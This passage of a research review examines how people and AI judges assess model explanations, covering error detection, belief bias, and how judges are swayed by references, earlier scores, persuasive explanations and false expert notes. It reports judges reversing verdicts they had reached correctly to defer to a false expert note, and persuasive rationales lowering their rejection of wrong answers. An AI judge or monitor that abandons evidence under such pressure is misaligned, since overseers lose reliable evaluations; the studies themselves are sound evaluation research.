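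The researchers left some of this reasoning unchanged and made a single edit to the rest. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and reworded the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

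Each of the 800 online participants saw one item. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
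| Hallucination | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest errors to spot, as the gap-filling account predicts, and they barely reduced agreement. They were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined ordinary output from six models. But the researchers note that some participants may have thought the deleted step too obvious to state. Those participants may have been right, because a gap that any reader can fill is hardly a serious error. The 39.4% figure could therefore understate how well people catch serious omissions.

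### The same errors under right and wrong verdicts

Omissions might be hard to spot whether or not the reader agrees with the verdict. An appendix to the study separates verdicts that matched the scenario's label (called "right" here) from those that did not. The table gives the percentage of participants who reported an error, followed by d′ and c, calculated with the formulas in the first section. Accepting clean reasoning counts as a hit, and accepting flawed reasoning as a false alarm.

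| Reasoning | Reported, right verdict | Reported, wrong verdict | d′, right | d′, wrong | c, right | c, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 27 | | | | |
| Omission | 31 | 48 | 1.25 | 0.56 | −1.12 | −0.33 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 | 1.88 | 1.53 | −0.81 | 0.15 |
| Hallucination | 51 | 78 | 1.78 | 1.39 | −0.86 | 0.08 |

When the verdict was right, participants reported fewer errors of every kind, but they also reported fewer errors in clean reasoning. Their criterion became more lenient by 0.8 to 1.0, a large shift, while their ability to tell flawed reasoning from clean did not fall. They still caught more than half of the contradictions, compared with a 4% rate of reported errors in clean reasoning. Readers who like the verdict therefore seem to keep reading but to need stronger evidence before calling something an error, much as Dube and colleagues concluded about syllogisms.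 Even so, participants failed to report 69% of the omissions and nearly half of the other errors.

The finding that d′ was higher under right verdicts is tentative. If the participants were spread evenly, each percentage describes about 100 people, so the 4% is about four people. If it had been eight, d′ for contradictions and hallucinations would have been almost the same under right and wrong verdicts. Each participant also gave only one answer, so each d′ combines answers from different people, which can distort it.

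Some of the 27% who found an error in clean reasoning behind a wrong verdict may also have been right. If an argument describes a scene accurately but reaches a moral conclusion most people reject, it probably contains a step they would also reject. Evans and colleagues faced the same difficulty with valid syllogisms that had false conclusions. Alternatively, as Park and colleagues suggest, some participants may have treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because a different verdict needs different reasoning to support it.

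### Why the correlations prove less

Park and colleagues give more prominence to correlations. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system rose together (r = 0.82), and people who reported an error tended to give lower ratings for both agreement (r = −0.29) and trust (r = −0.45). Finding an error is a good reason to stop agreeing, and participants answered the question about errors before they rated their agreement, so the correlation between the two doesn't establish that agreement makes people overlook errors.

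Their ratings of flawed reasoning fit this simpler account. Participants who reported an error averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who missed it averaged 4.08 and 3.12, close to the ratings for clean reasoning. Noticing an error could have lowered both ratings, and people who noticed nothing had no reason to change theirs. When the verdict was right, agreement averaged 5.86 for clean reasoning and 4.62 for reasoning with a contradiction. This also suggests that errors lower agreement, although the two conditions used different scenarios.

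Wrong verdicts lowered agreement by two to three points and raised reports of errors, so combining right and wrong verdicts would produce a negative correlation between agreement and reported errors even if agreement had no effect on attention. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. The comparison of right and wrong verdicts is better evidence because the researchers chose each item's verdict.

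The correlation between agreement and trust is even less surprising, because someone who thinks a system has just made a bad moral judgement has a sensible reason not to trust it with similar ones, whatever they think of its reasoning.

The study also randomly varied the tone of the reasoning, making it hedged (with words such as "might"), neutral or confident (with words such as "definitely"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged items, 47.0% of neutral items and 40.5% of confident items, but tone hardly affected their agreement or trust. These averages seem to include reasoning without errors, because the three flawed conditions alone average about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less likely to report errors, real or imagined, without making them worse at recognising real ones.

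### Ratings follow the answer

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, collected ratings of the explanations themselves. Their 136 participants each read eight short passages with a question, an answer and, in most conditions, an explanation. They had to identify which four answers were right and which four were wrong. In one passage, Genghis Khan receives the title Khagan after his death. When asked for his posthumous title, the model answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the heatmap highlighted the words "posthumously declared", which look relevant to the question.

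Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers and 261 of the 544 wrong ones. They could tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.7) but were strongly inclined to accept both (c of about −0.8). Explanations did not make them noticeably better at telling the two apart. Participants judged between 72% and 81% of the answers correctly with heatmaps, compared with 79% without an explanation. With written explanations, the range was 68% to 77%, compared with 73% without one. The differences were not significant, but the study was too small to rule out modest ones.

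After each question, participants rated the explanation's quality and helpfulness. Whether the answer was right affected these ratings much more than the type of explanation did. Participants never learned which answers were right, so the effect came from their own view of the answer, from real differences between the explanations, or from both.

Heatmaps from two feature attribution methods, integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the 15 words with the highest scores. In another condition, the highlighting came from people who had answered the questions themselves, but participants believed it came from an AI. Participants rated the human highlighting 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, even though it contained no information about how any model worked. Highlighting just the answer in the passage earned ratings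 similar to those for the human highlighting.

Participants were asked how much the explanation helped them to assess the answer, and highlighting that leads straight to the relevant sentence does help with that, so their ratings were not necessarily mistaken. It would be a mistake, though, to read such ratings as evidence about the model. Pafla and colleagues use the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by whether it matches what one expected to see, and they admit to having done so themselves. While preparing the study, they thought well of a machine heatmap when it highlighted the words they would have chosen and felt frustrated when it did not.

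Participants who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately (r = −0.38), as did those who found its explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). These correlations partly reflect the study's design. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so accuracy varied mostly on the wrong ones, and suspicious participants were bound to do better. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same suspicion might have lowered their accuracy.

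### Older experiments on catching a model's mistakes

Two studies from before chatbots were widespread tested whether people could use an explanation to catch a faulty model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment and added, for instance, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw how it worked and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in both cases.

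The first experiment, with 1,250 people, ended with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Participants who could see the model's formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who could not. Yet those who saw the two-feature version were the best at predicting the model's prices, so understanding the model did not ensure that people would catch its mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

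Agreement with the verdict does not explain this failure. People who had no model gave the odd apartment a lower price, so participants' own expectations would have led them away from the mistake. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistake. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms had the same effect. The researchers suspect that the formula gave participants so much to look at that they overlooked the bathrooms. The third experiment can't show that estimating first helped, because participants also saw their first estimate when they made their final one and no longer had to guess the model's prediction.

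Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sold animal-recognition models. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with a model's breed label and a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the label. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One defective model had learned to rely on the background, and another had learned from photographs with wrong labels. The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heatmap. SmoothGrad, one of the three, averages the gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added.

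| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, and most said they did so because of its predictions. They also rejected two other models for predicting wrong labels, one with part of its network reset to random values and one they saw tested on unfamiliar breeds. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background, which can still predict the right label when the background matches the animal. Most noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

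Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people relied mainly on predictions. However, the background model's median rating was two points below the sound model's with two of the three heatmaps, so participants did not ignore the heatmaps altogether. The researchers also warn that dog breeds are familiar, and that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about. Judging a model by its mistakes is reasonable where evaluators can recognise them, but it fails to detect a defect that has not yet caused a mistake.

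Later studies mostly use written explanations, and people pay attention to them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with help from an AI system and the evidence it had used. They reported using its explanations 55.5% of the time when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Some noticed errors because an explanation did not match the evidence, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Adebayo and colleagues' participants had no comparable evidence to check a heatmap against.

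Written explanations also persuade people to accept wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judges correct. Participants judged more answers correct when they saw a model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. False trust was very high when explanations gave only an answer's merits, and lowest when they gave both its merits and drawbacks.

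False trust, the share of answers judged correct that were wrong, can fall even when participants accept more wrong answers. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning judged 64.5% of answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. With a summary of the reasoning, the figures were 58.5% and 43.6%. False trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning, but participants wrongly accepted about 27% of all the answers they saw, compared with 26% with the summary.

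### When the explanation changes the verdict

In all these studies, the explanation may also have changed what people thought of the answer. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured this reverse effect with 3,000 human judgements. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life from two standard tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and kept the answer marked correct and one wrong answer for each. For each answer, a language model wrote one rationale arguing that it was plausible and another arguing that it was not.

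One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is "bedroom". The rationale for this answer mentions comfort and quiet, while the one against it mentions that many people share a bedroom. Neither adds any fact about the person in the question.

Participants saw an answer with one or both rationales and rated the answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). An earlier study by some of the same researchers had collected ratings without rationales. The table gives the averages from the 2025 version of the paper, *Everything is Plausible*.

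| Test and answer | No rationale | In favour | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, gold | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQa, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, gold | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

A rationale against the gold answer lowered that answer's plausibility rating by more than a point, even though the questions were about common sense, on which everyone has some expertise. On Social IQa, the gold answer then scored slightly lower (2.72) than a wrong answer with a rationale in its favour (2.81).

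Even rationales in favour of gold answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that an obvious answer is merely plausible undersells it. The earlier ratings also came from a separate study, whose participants may have used the scale differently. Comparing the rationales with each other avoids that problem. Answers scored between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher with a rationale in favour than with one against, whichever test they came from and whether they were right or wrong.

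People can also change sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave up their own position for the AI's opposing one in 21.0% of cases. These changes were often improvements. In the fact-checking part, where the AI was always right, participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

Participants in the two studies didn't rate the explanations, so the results don't show how much of a good rating comes from an explanation's persuasiveness. But they cast doubt on the assumption that evaluators start with a fixed opinion and check the explanation against it. In Park and colleagues' study, for instance, some participants who agreed with a verdict may have had no view of it until they read the reasoning. Asking participants for their opinion of the scenario beforehand would have identified these people.

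### Errors that belief does not explain

Belief bias may account for only a small part of the errors people make when they have little idea of the answer. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from González, Bansal and colleagues' (2020) *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, people read or heard a system's explanation and decided whether to trust its answer. The questions came from real Google searches, and the system answered half of them correctly. Each of the seven conditions had 75 participants, who gained 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one.

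Participants who heard only the answer made the right decision 57.2% of the time. This rose to 68.1% when participants also heard how confident the system was, and to 75.6% when they heard a sentence from Wikipedia as well. A whole paragraph produced the highest accuracy on screen, 77.6%, but accuracy was only 70.4% when it was read aloud. Explanations helped here, perhaps because they gave participants facts they did not already know. The highlighting in the previous section's sentiment tasks only pointed to words participants could already see.

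One of the researchers sorted the mistakes that participants made with explanations into three kinds:

- In 60–65% of cases, the explanation sounded plausible but did not answer the question. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system gave Saint Anthony of Padua and a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest and friar.
- In 30–35%, the explanation shared words with the question. Asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system said 30 and quoted a sentence beginning "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The sentence went on to include the American League and to say that each league has 15.
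- In 3–5%, participants relied on what they already believed. Asked where in the body the longest bone is, the system answered "femur". People who know that the femur is the longest bone may have accepted this although it names the bone instead of saying where it is.

The study's design partly explains the low figure for belief bias. Most people do not know the patron saint of adoptive parents, so they had no belief to rely on. The researchers had also removed ambiguous questions and questions that the system answered correctly but with an explanation that failed to justify the answer. The latter are the cases where a reader who knows the answer might approve of bad support. Participants also judged the answer, not the explanation, so accepting a right answer for a bad reason would not have counted as a mistake.

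The categories also overlap, and only one person assigned them. Someone who accepts a priest as a plausible patron saint is relying on a general expectation about saints, even if they have no belief about this one. The study is still a useful corrective, because most of the errors it recorded would remain if evaluators did not know the right answer. Withholding the gold answer would not stop them from being misled by plausible but irrelevant information.

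Participants' opinions of the system were a poor guide to how much it helped them. In every condition that gave the system's confidence or an explanation, at least 80% of participants called it helpful. These ratings differed little between most of those conditions, although participants' accuracy differed by up to about 10 points. Half of those who heard only the answer also called the system helpful.

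### Telling only one group the answer

No known experiment shows the gold answer to only some of the people judging a model's explanations, as the test described in the first section would. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran this test with AI evaluators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Seeing the gold answer did not make the evaluators better at finding flawed reasoning behind correct answers, but people may behave differently.

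Park and colleagues' materials have two drawbacks for this test. Most people already have an opinion about a moral scenario, so telling them the label might change little. Participants also reported errors in only 4% of clean items with right verdicts, which leaves almost no room for knowing the answer to lower that figure. The trivia questions that González, Bansal and colleagues used would work better, because few people can answer them unaided. The test would need to include the questions the researchers removed, in which a right answer came with an explanation that failed to support it.

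## How AI judges are swayed by references, prior beliefs and cues

An AI judge is a language model used to grade the answers, reasoning or behaviour of other models. Its prompt contains at least a candidate answer and usually the question. It may also contain an explanation, a source document, the gold answer, a score from an earlier round or a reviewer's opinion, and each of these can change the verdict. Researchers can measure these changes more cleanly in AI judges than in people, because a judge can grade the same answer with and without the added material and has no memory of the previous prompt.

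Most of this research concerns how judges grade answers, though Yeadon and colleagues' AI evaluators looked for flawed reasoning. In the experiments on references, explanations, scores and notes, the judges graded answers, summaries or completed tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence of how they would judge an explanation.

### The question and the judge's own beliefs

Even the question can influence a judge, because it may lead the judge to think of its own answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the false answers in a set that paired true answers with invented ones. It wrongly flagged 54% of the true answers when it saw the question as well as the answer, and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers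 not flagged, was 0.145 higher without the question.

The researchers suggest that the judge recalled what it believed the answer to be and marked down anything different. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not account for the whole effect. Oddly, the judge did better when it wasn't given the question. It may have detected differences in style between the true and invented answers.

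Giving a judge a reference answer does not reliably override its beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference answer with a false one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original and one matching the replacement. The judges had to grade by the reference they were given, so a candidate that matched a false reference counted as correct. Some replacements were random answers of the same type and others were plausible. For a question about a goalkeeper, the random replacement for "Gianluigi Buffon" was "Joyce John II", who was not a footballer, and the plausible one was "Jens Lehmann", another goalkeeper.

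The table shows the percentage of candidate answers that five of the judges each graded correctly on science questions, first with the original reference and then with the replacement. The original scores differ slightly between columns because the two kinds of replacement used different sets of items.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
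| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

A judge that relied only on correct beliefs would score about 0%, because it would reject the candidate that matched the false reference and accept the true one. A judge that accepted only candidates that both matched the reference and seemed true would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% looks like the second pattern, and Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the false reference. GPT-4o probably used both the reference and its own beliefs.

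The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of current judges because larger models did no better than smaller ones. But newer judges may have little trouble with a test this simple. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which works through a problem before answering, lost far less than the ordinary version.

The cause is also in some doubt. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the gold answer and replaced the gold answer with the judge's. Accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that judges fail when a reference conflicts with their beliefs. But if that were the cause, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference, which conflicted with the judge's belief, than with the replacement, which matched it. Perhaps judges hold weaker beliefs about questions they get wrong.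 That would fit the study's finding that false references did less damage on facts that change quickly, about which models' beliefs are likely to be weaker.

### Whether to give the judge a gold answer

A judge that does follow a reference can still misuse it. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained one. The judge saw each summary alone, with the original article, with a correct summary written by a person, or with both. In the table, d′ and c are calculated with the formulas in the first section, and a sentence counts as accepted if the judge did not flag it.

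| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Errors flagged (%) | Correct sentences flagged (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 93 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 95 | 85 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Article | 0.769 | 84 | 31 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Article and reference | 0.618 | 93 | 70 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reference summary alone did not help the judge, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. A summary leaves out most of the article, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. The judge seems to have treated such sentences as errors. It became much stricter and worse at telling good sentences from bad.

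Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores, but the result comes from only one dataset and one judge. It also depends on how a second model matched the judge's criticisms to sentences.

On questions with a single right answer, seeing the gold answer helped the judge. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 when it also saw a supporting text, and 0.919 when it saw the gold answer instead of the text. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct candidate repeats the gold answer. But the judge also caught slightly more false answers with the gold answer than with the text (88% compared with 85%). Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer but does harm when it is one of many.

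Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that references helped even on open-ended tasks. Their 11 judges chose which of two responses better followed an instruction, sometimes with a reference written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with human annotators. Judges chose correctly 79.1% of the time when they had a reference and detailed guidance on using it. Without a reference, they scored 72.3% to 73.7% on three prompts that just asked for a choice. With a reference but little guidance, they scored only 74.0% or 74.8%, depending on the prompt. Weaker judges gained most over the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.5% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama-3.1-70B.

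Several differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. The judge in the news experiment assessed each sentence separately, so extra strictness led directly to false alarms, whereas a judge choosing between two responses can be stricter with both without changing its choice. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues report that references also helped when judges scored responses one at a time.

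The references also served different purposes. In the news experiment, the judge already had the article, which was the only source that could settle whether a sentence was true. A judge deciding how well a response follows an instruction may lack the relevant facts, and a good reference can supply them. It can also show what a complete response looks like, which matters when the judge is comparing responses rather than checking whether a sentence is accurate.

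Summarisation itself does not seem to be the obstacle. On a dataset of summaries written to meet specific requests, Shi and colleagues' guided prompt raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%, while a reference with little guidance raised it only from 70.2% to 70.7%. Telling the judge in the news experiment that the reference might omit true sentences could therefore have prevented many of its false alarms. Repeating that experiment with fuller guidance, and with pairs of summaries, would show which difference matters most.

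The dispute matters for judging explanations because a question may have one right answer but several accurate explanations. A judge given a model explanation as a reference is therefore closer to the case in the news experiment, and it may penalise a faithful explanation for mentioning something the reference leaves out.

### Explanations of the answer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the explanations. Its 14 judges graded answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. The main set had 84 right and 96 wrong answers. The judges always received the image and the question but never the gold answer.

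GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations. For the plain explanations, it received an answer and had to justify it. Other explanations were either the reasoning it had produced while answering or that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasive techniques, such as threats or expert endorsement.

With plain explanations, the average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. To calculate d′ and c, take the acceptance rate for right answers as the hit rate H and the acceptance rate for wrong answers as the false alarm rate F. Without explanations, H = 0.767 and F = 0.576:

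d′ = 0.729 − 0.192 = 0.54

c = −½ (0.729 + 0.192) = −0.46

With plain explanations, H = 0.874 and F = 0.703:

d′ = 1.146 − 0.533 = 0.61

c = −½ (1.146 + 0.533) = −0.84

The explanations made the judges considerably more lenient but hardly changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, overall accuracy fell by less than two points and did not reflect the shift.

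Averaging the rates over different judges can distort d′, just as pooling people's answers can. Cai and colleagues also calculated the changes for each judge and then averaged them, with similar results. On average, c fell by 0.39 and d′ rose by 0.04, with an uncertainty range for d′ from −0.16 to +0.26. Judges varied widely, with d′ falling by 0.28 for Gemini 3 Flash and rising by the same amount for one of the InternVL models, although estimates for single judges are imprecise with so few answers.

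Explanations that used persuasive techniques lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by an average of 12.5 points, about the same as plain explanations (12.7 points). The techniques that raters found most persuasive had no larger effect than the others. Explanations could also sway judges that knew the answer. On 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

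Two controls tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. The first was an empty explanation, which described examining the image carefully and weighing the relevant factors but contained nothing about the question. It made judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. The second was the reasoning for a different question in the same field, which raised c by 0.95, and judges rejected 54% of the right answers.

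Judges evidently took in what the explanations said. They also seem to have counted an irrelevant explanation against the answer, although the prompt asked only whether the answer was correct. This is the experiment's closest measure of how judges assess explanations, and it suggests that they can recognise a gross mismatch. The experiment does not test whether they would notice one false step in an otherwise relevant explanation.

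Explanations did not make two judges more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. Its c rose by about 0.12 whether the explanation was real or empty, so the content seems to have made little difference to its strictness. With explanations, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5% instead of 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7% instead of 22.6%), so its d′ rose by 0.50. But empty explanations raised its d′ by 0.29, which suggests that much of the gain did not depend on the explanations' content. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, plausible explanations did mislead Luna.

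Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar comparison with text alone in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They concluded that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can sometimes use it to catch errors. The table shows one judge of each kind on 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B, the model being judged, had answered only 116 correctly. The percentages, d′ and c are recalculated from the published results to treat right and wrong answers separately.

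| Judge and material | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 50 | 16 | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86 | 4 | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 29 | 9 | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 8 | 44 | 1.59 | 0.64 |

Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its d′ fell. It became much stricter, which improved its score because most of the answers were wrong. The same calculation gives a slightly lower d′ for the other two strong judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. On these questions, at least, seeing the reasoning made strong judges stricter but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

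On easy mathematics problems, by contrast, seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B misleadingly appear to be a better judge. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because 94% of the answers were right, but it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

The quality of the writing also affected the judges. All of them accepted more wrong answers after reading reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1 than after reading reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a weaker model. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false facts had a stronger effect.

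### Earlier scores

Developers often ask a judge to reassess a revised answer while its earlier score is still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. They had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. Without telling the judges, the researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

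Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 points. The eighth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered its scores by only 0.01.

The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. If this is anchoring, a lower earlier score should reduce the new score more. With GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. With the same judge and one summary, a higher earlier score did lead to a higher new one.

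GPT-4.1 may have reacted mainly to being told that the text had already failed. Testing earlier scores above the pass mark would help to distinguish this from anchoring, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only failing scores.

They also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a business compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The classifier had labelled another 219 messages correctly. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for these, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

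### Someone else's opinion

A judge that can investigate for itself should need other opinions less. In Brown, Pahwa and colleagues' *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task. They could read a full record of the agent's actions, run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers first had each judge assess the work three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessment with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

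When a judge's verdict was correct, the expert's note contradicting it was false. All four judges still reversed some correct verdicts on every one of the five datasets, as many as 40% in one case. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but then failed the agent in deference to the expert.

The wording of the note made a large difference. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed tasks and marked which kinds of error they contained. It marked more errors when told in the note that an error was present than when asked to check for one. The word "definitely" had more effect than "might", and an expert's claim had more effect than an earlier AI judge's. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts on whether a task was complete. On four of the five datasets,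 false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success.

A judge normally has reason to give an expert's opinion some weight before investigating, but much less reason to defer to it after finding decisive evidence against it. The two Claude judges seem to have usually deferred anyway in the cases where the note made them wrong. A panel of three language models concluded that in 67–75% of these cases, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. However, the panel knew the correct verdict when it classified the cases, and hindsight may have made the judge's earlier reasoning look more settled than it was.

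The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in to the note on runs where they took more steps. The researchers interpret this as the judges looking for ways to justify the note. Task difficulty could also explain it, since harder tasks take longer to check and leave more room for doubt.

The note was also right whenever the judge had been wrong, because it always contradicted the judge. It corrected 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts and overturned 18% of its correct ones. At those rates, a note that always disagrees does more harm than good if the judge alone is right more than 62.5% of the time.

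### Warnings and solving first

The easiest remedy to apply, which three of the studies tested, is an instruction that tells the judge what to follow or ignore. Lee and colleagues told the judge more firmly to follow the reference, Kapetanovic and colleagues told it to disregard earlier scores and labels, and Brown and colleagues told it not to defer to any stated verdict.

| Influence on the judge | Damage measured | Ordinary prompt | With instruction |
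|---|---|---|---|
| Random false reference, GPT-4o on science questions | Accuracy lost (points) | 48.7 | 34.1 |
| Failing earlier score, GPT-4.1 on one summary | Score lost (out of 5) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| False earlier label, GPT-4.1 on 219 messages | Accuracy lost (points) | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| False expert note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | 18 | 5 |

The two best results both need qualifying. The warning about earlier labels worked less well on the 222 messages that the older classifier had mislabelled, where GPT-4.1 still corrected only 22.5% when it saw the old label, compared with 29.7% when it didn't. The instruction not to defer to other verdicts also made the judge discount true notes, and it corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues wrote this instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, and they say a more general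 one would probably do worse.

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence instructions on ten judges that had received persuasive explanations. With the most effective one, "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct", judges rejected wrong answers 25% more often than with explanations alone. Asking judges to be stricter is a natural correction, since the explanations had mainly made them more lenient. But the instruction's effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another, so it needs to be tested separately on each judge.

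The second most effective instruction, "Determine your own answer before verifying the candidate", increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13%. This was a weak test of solving first, because the judges had little or no opportunity to work out an answer before they saw the candidate's. The same prompt required them to output only a letter, and the researchers had set their reasoning to the lowest level available.

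In Shi and colleagues' experiments, having some of the judges write their own response first raised their accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.3%. The same prompt with GPT-4o's response instead gave 74.0%. A judge's own answer is useful only if it is good, because a wrong answer becomes a false reference that matches the judge's prior beliefs.

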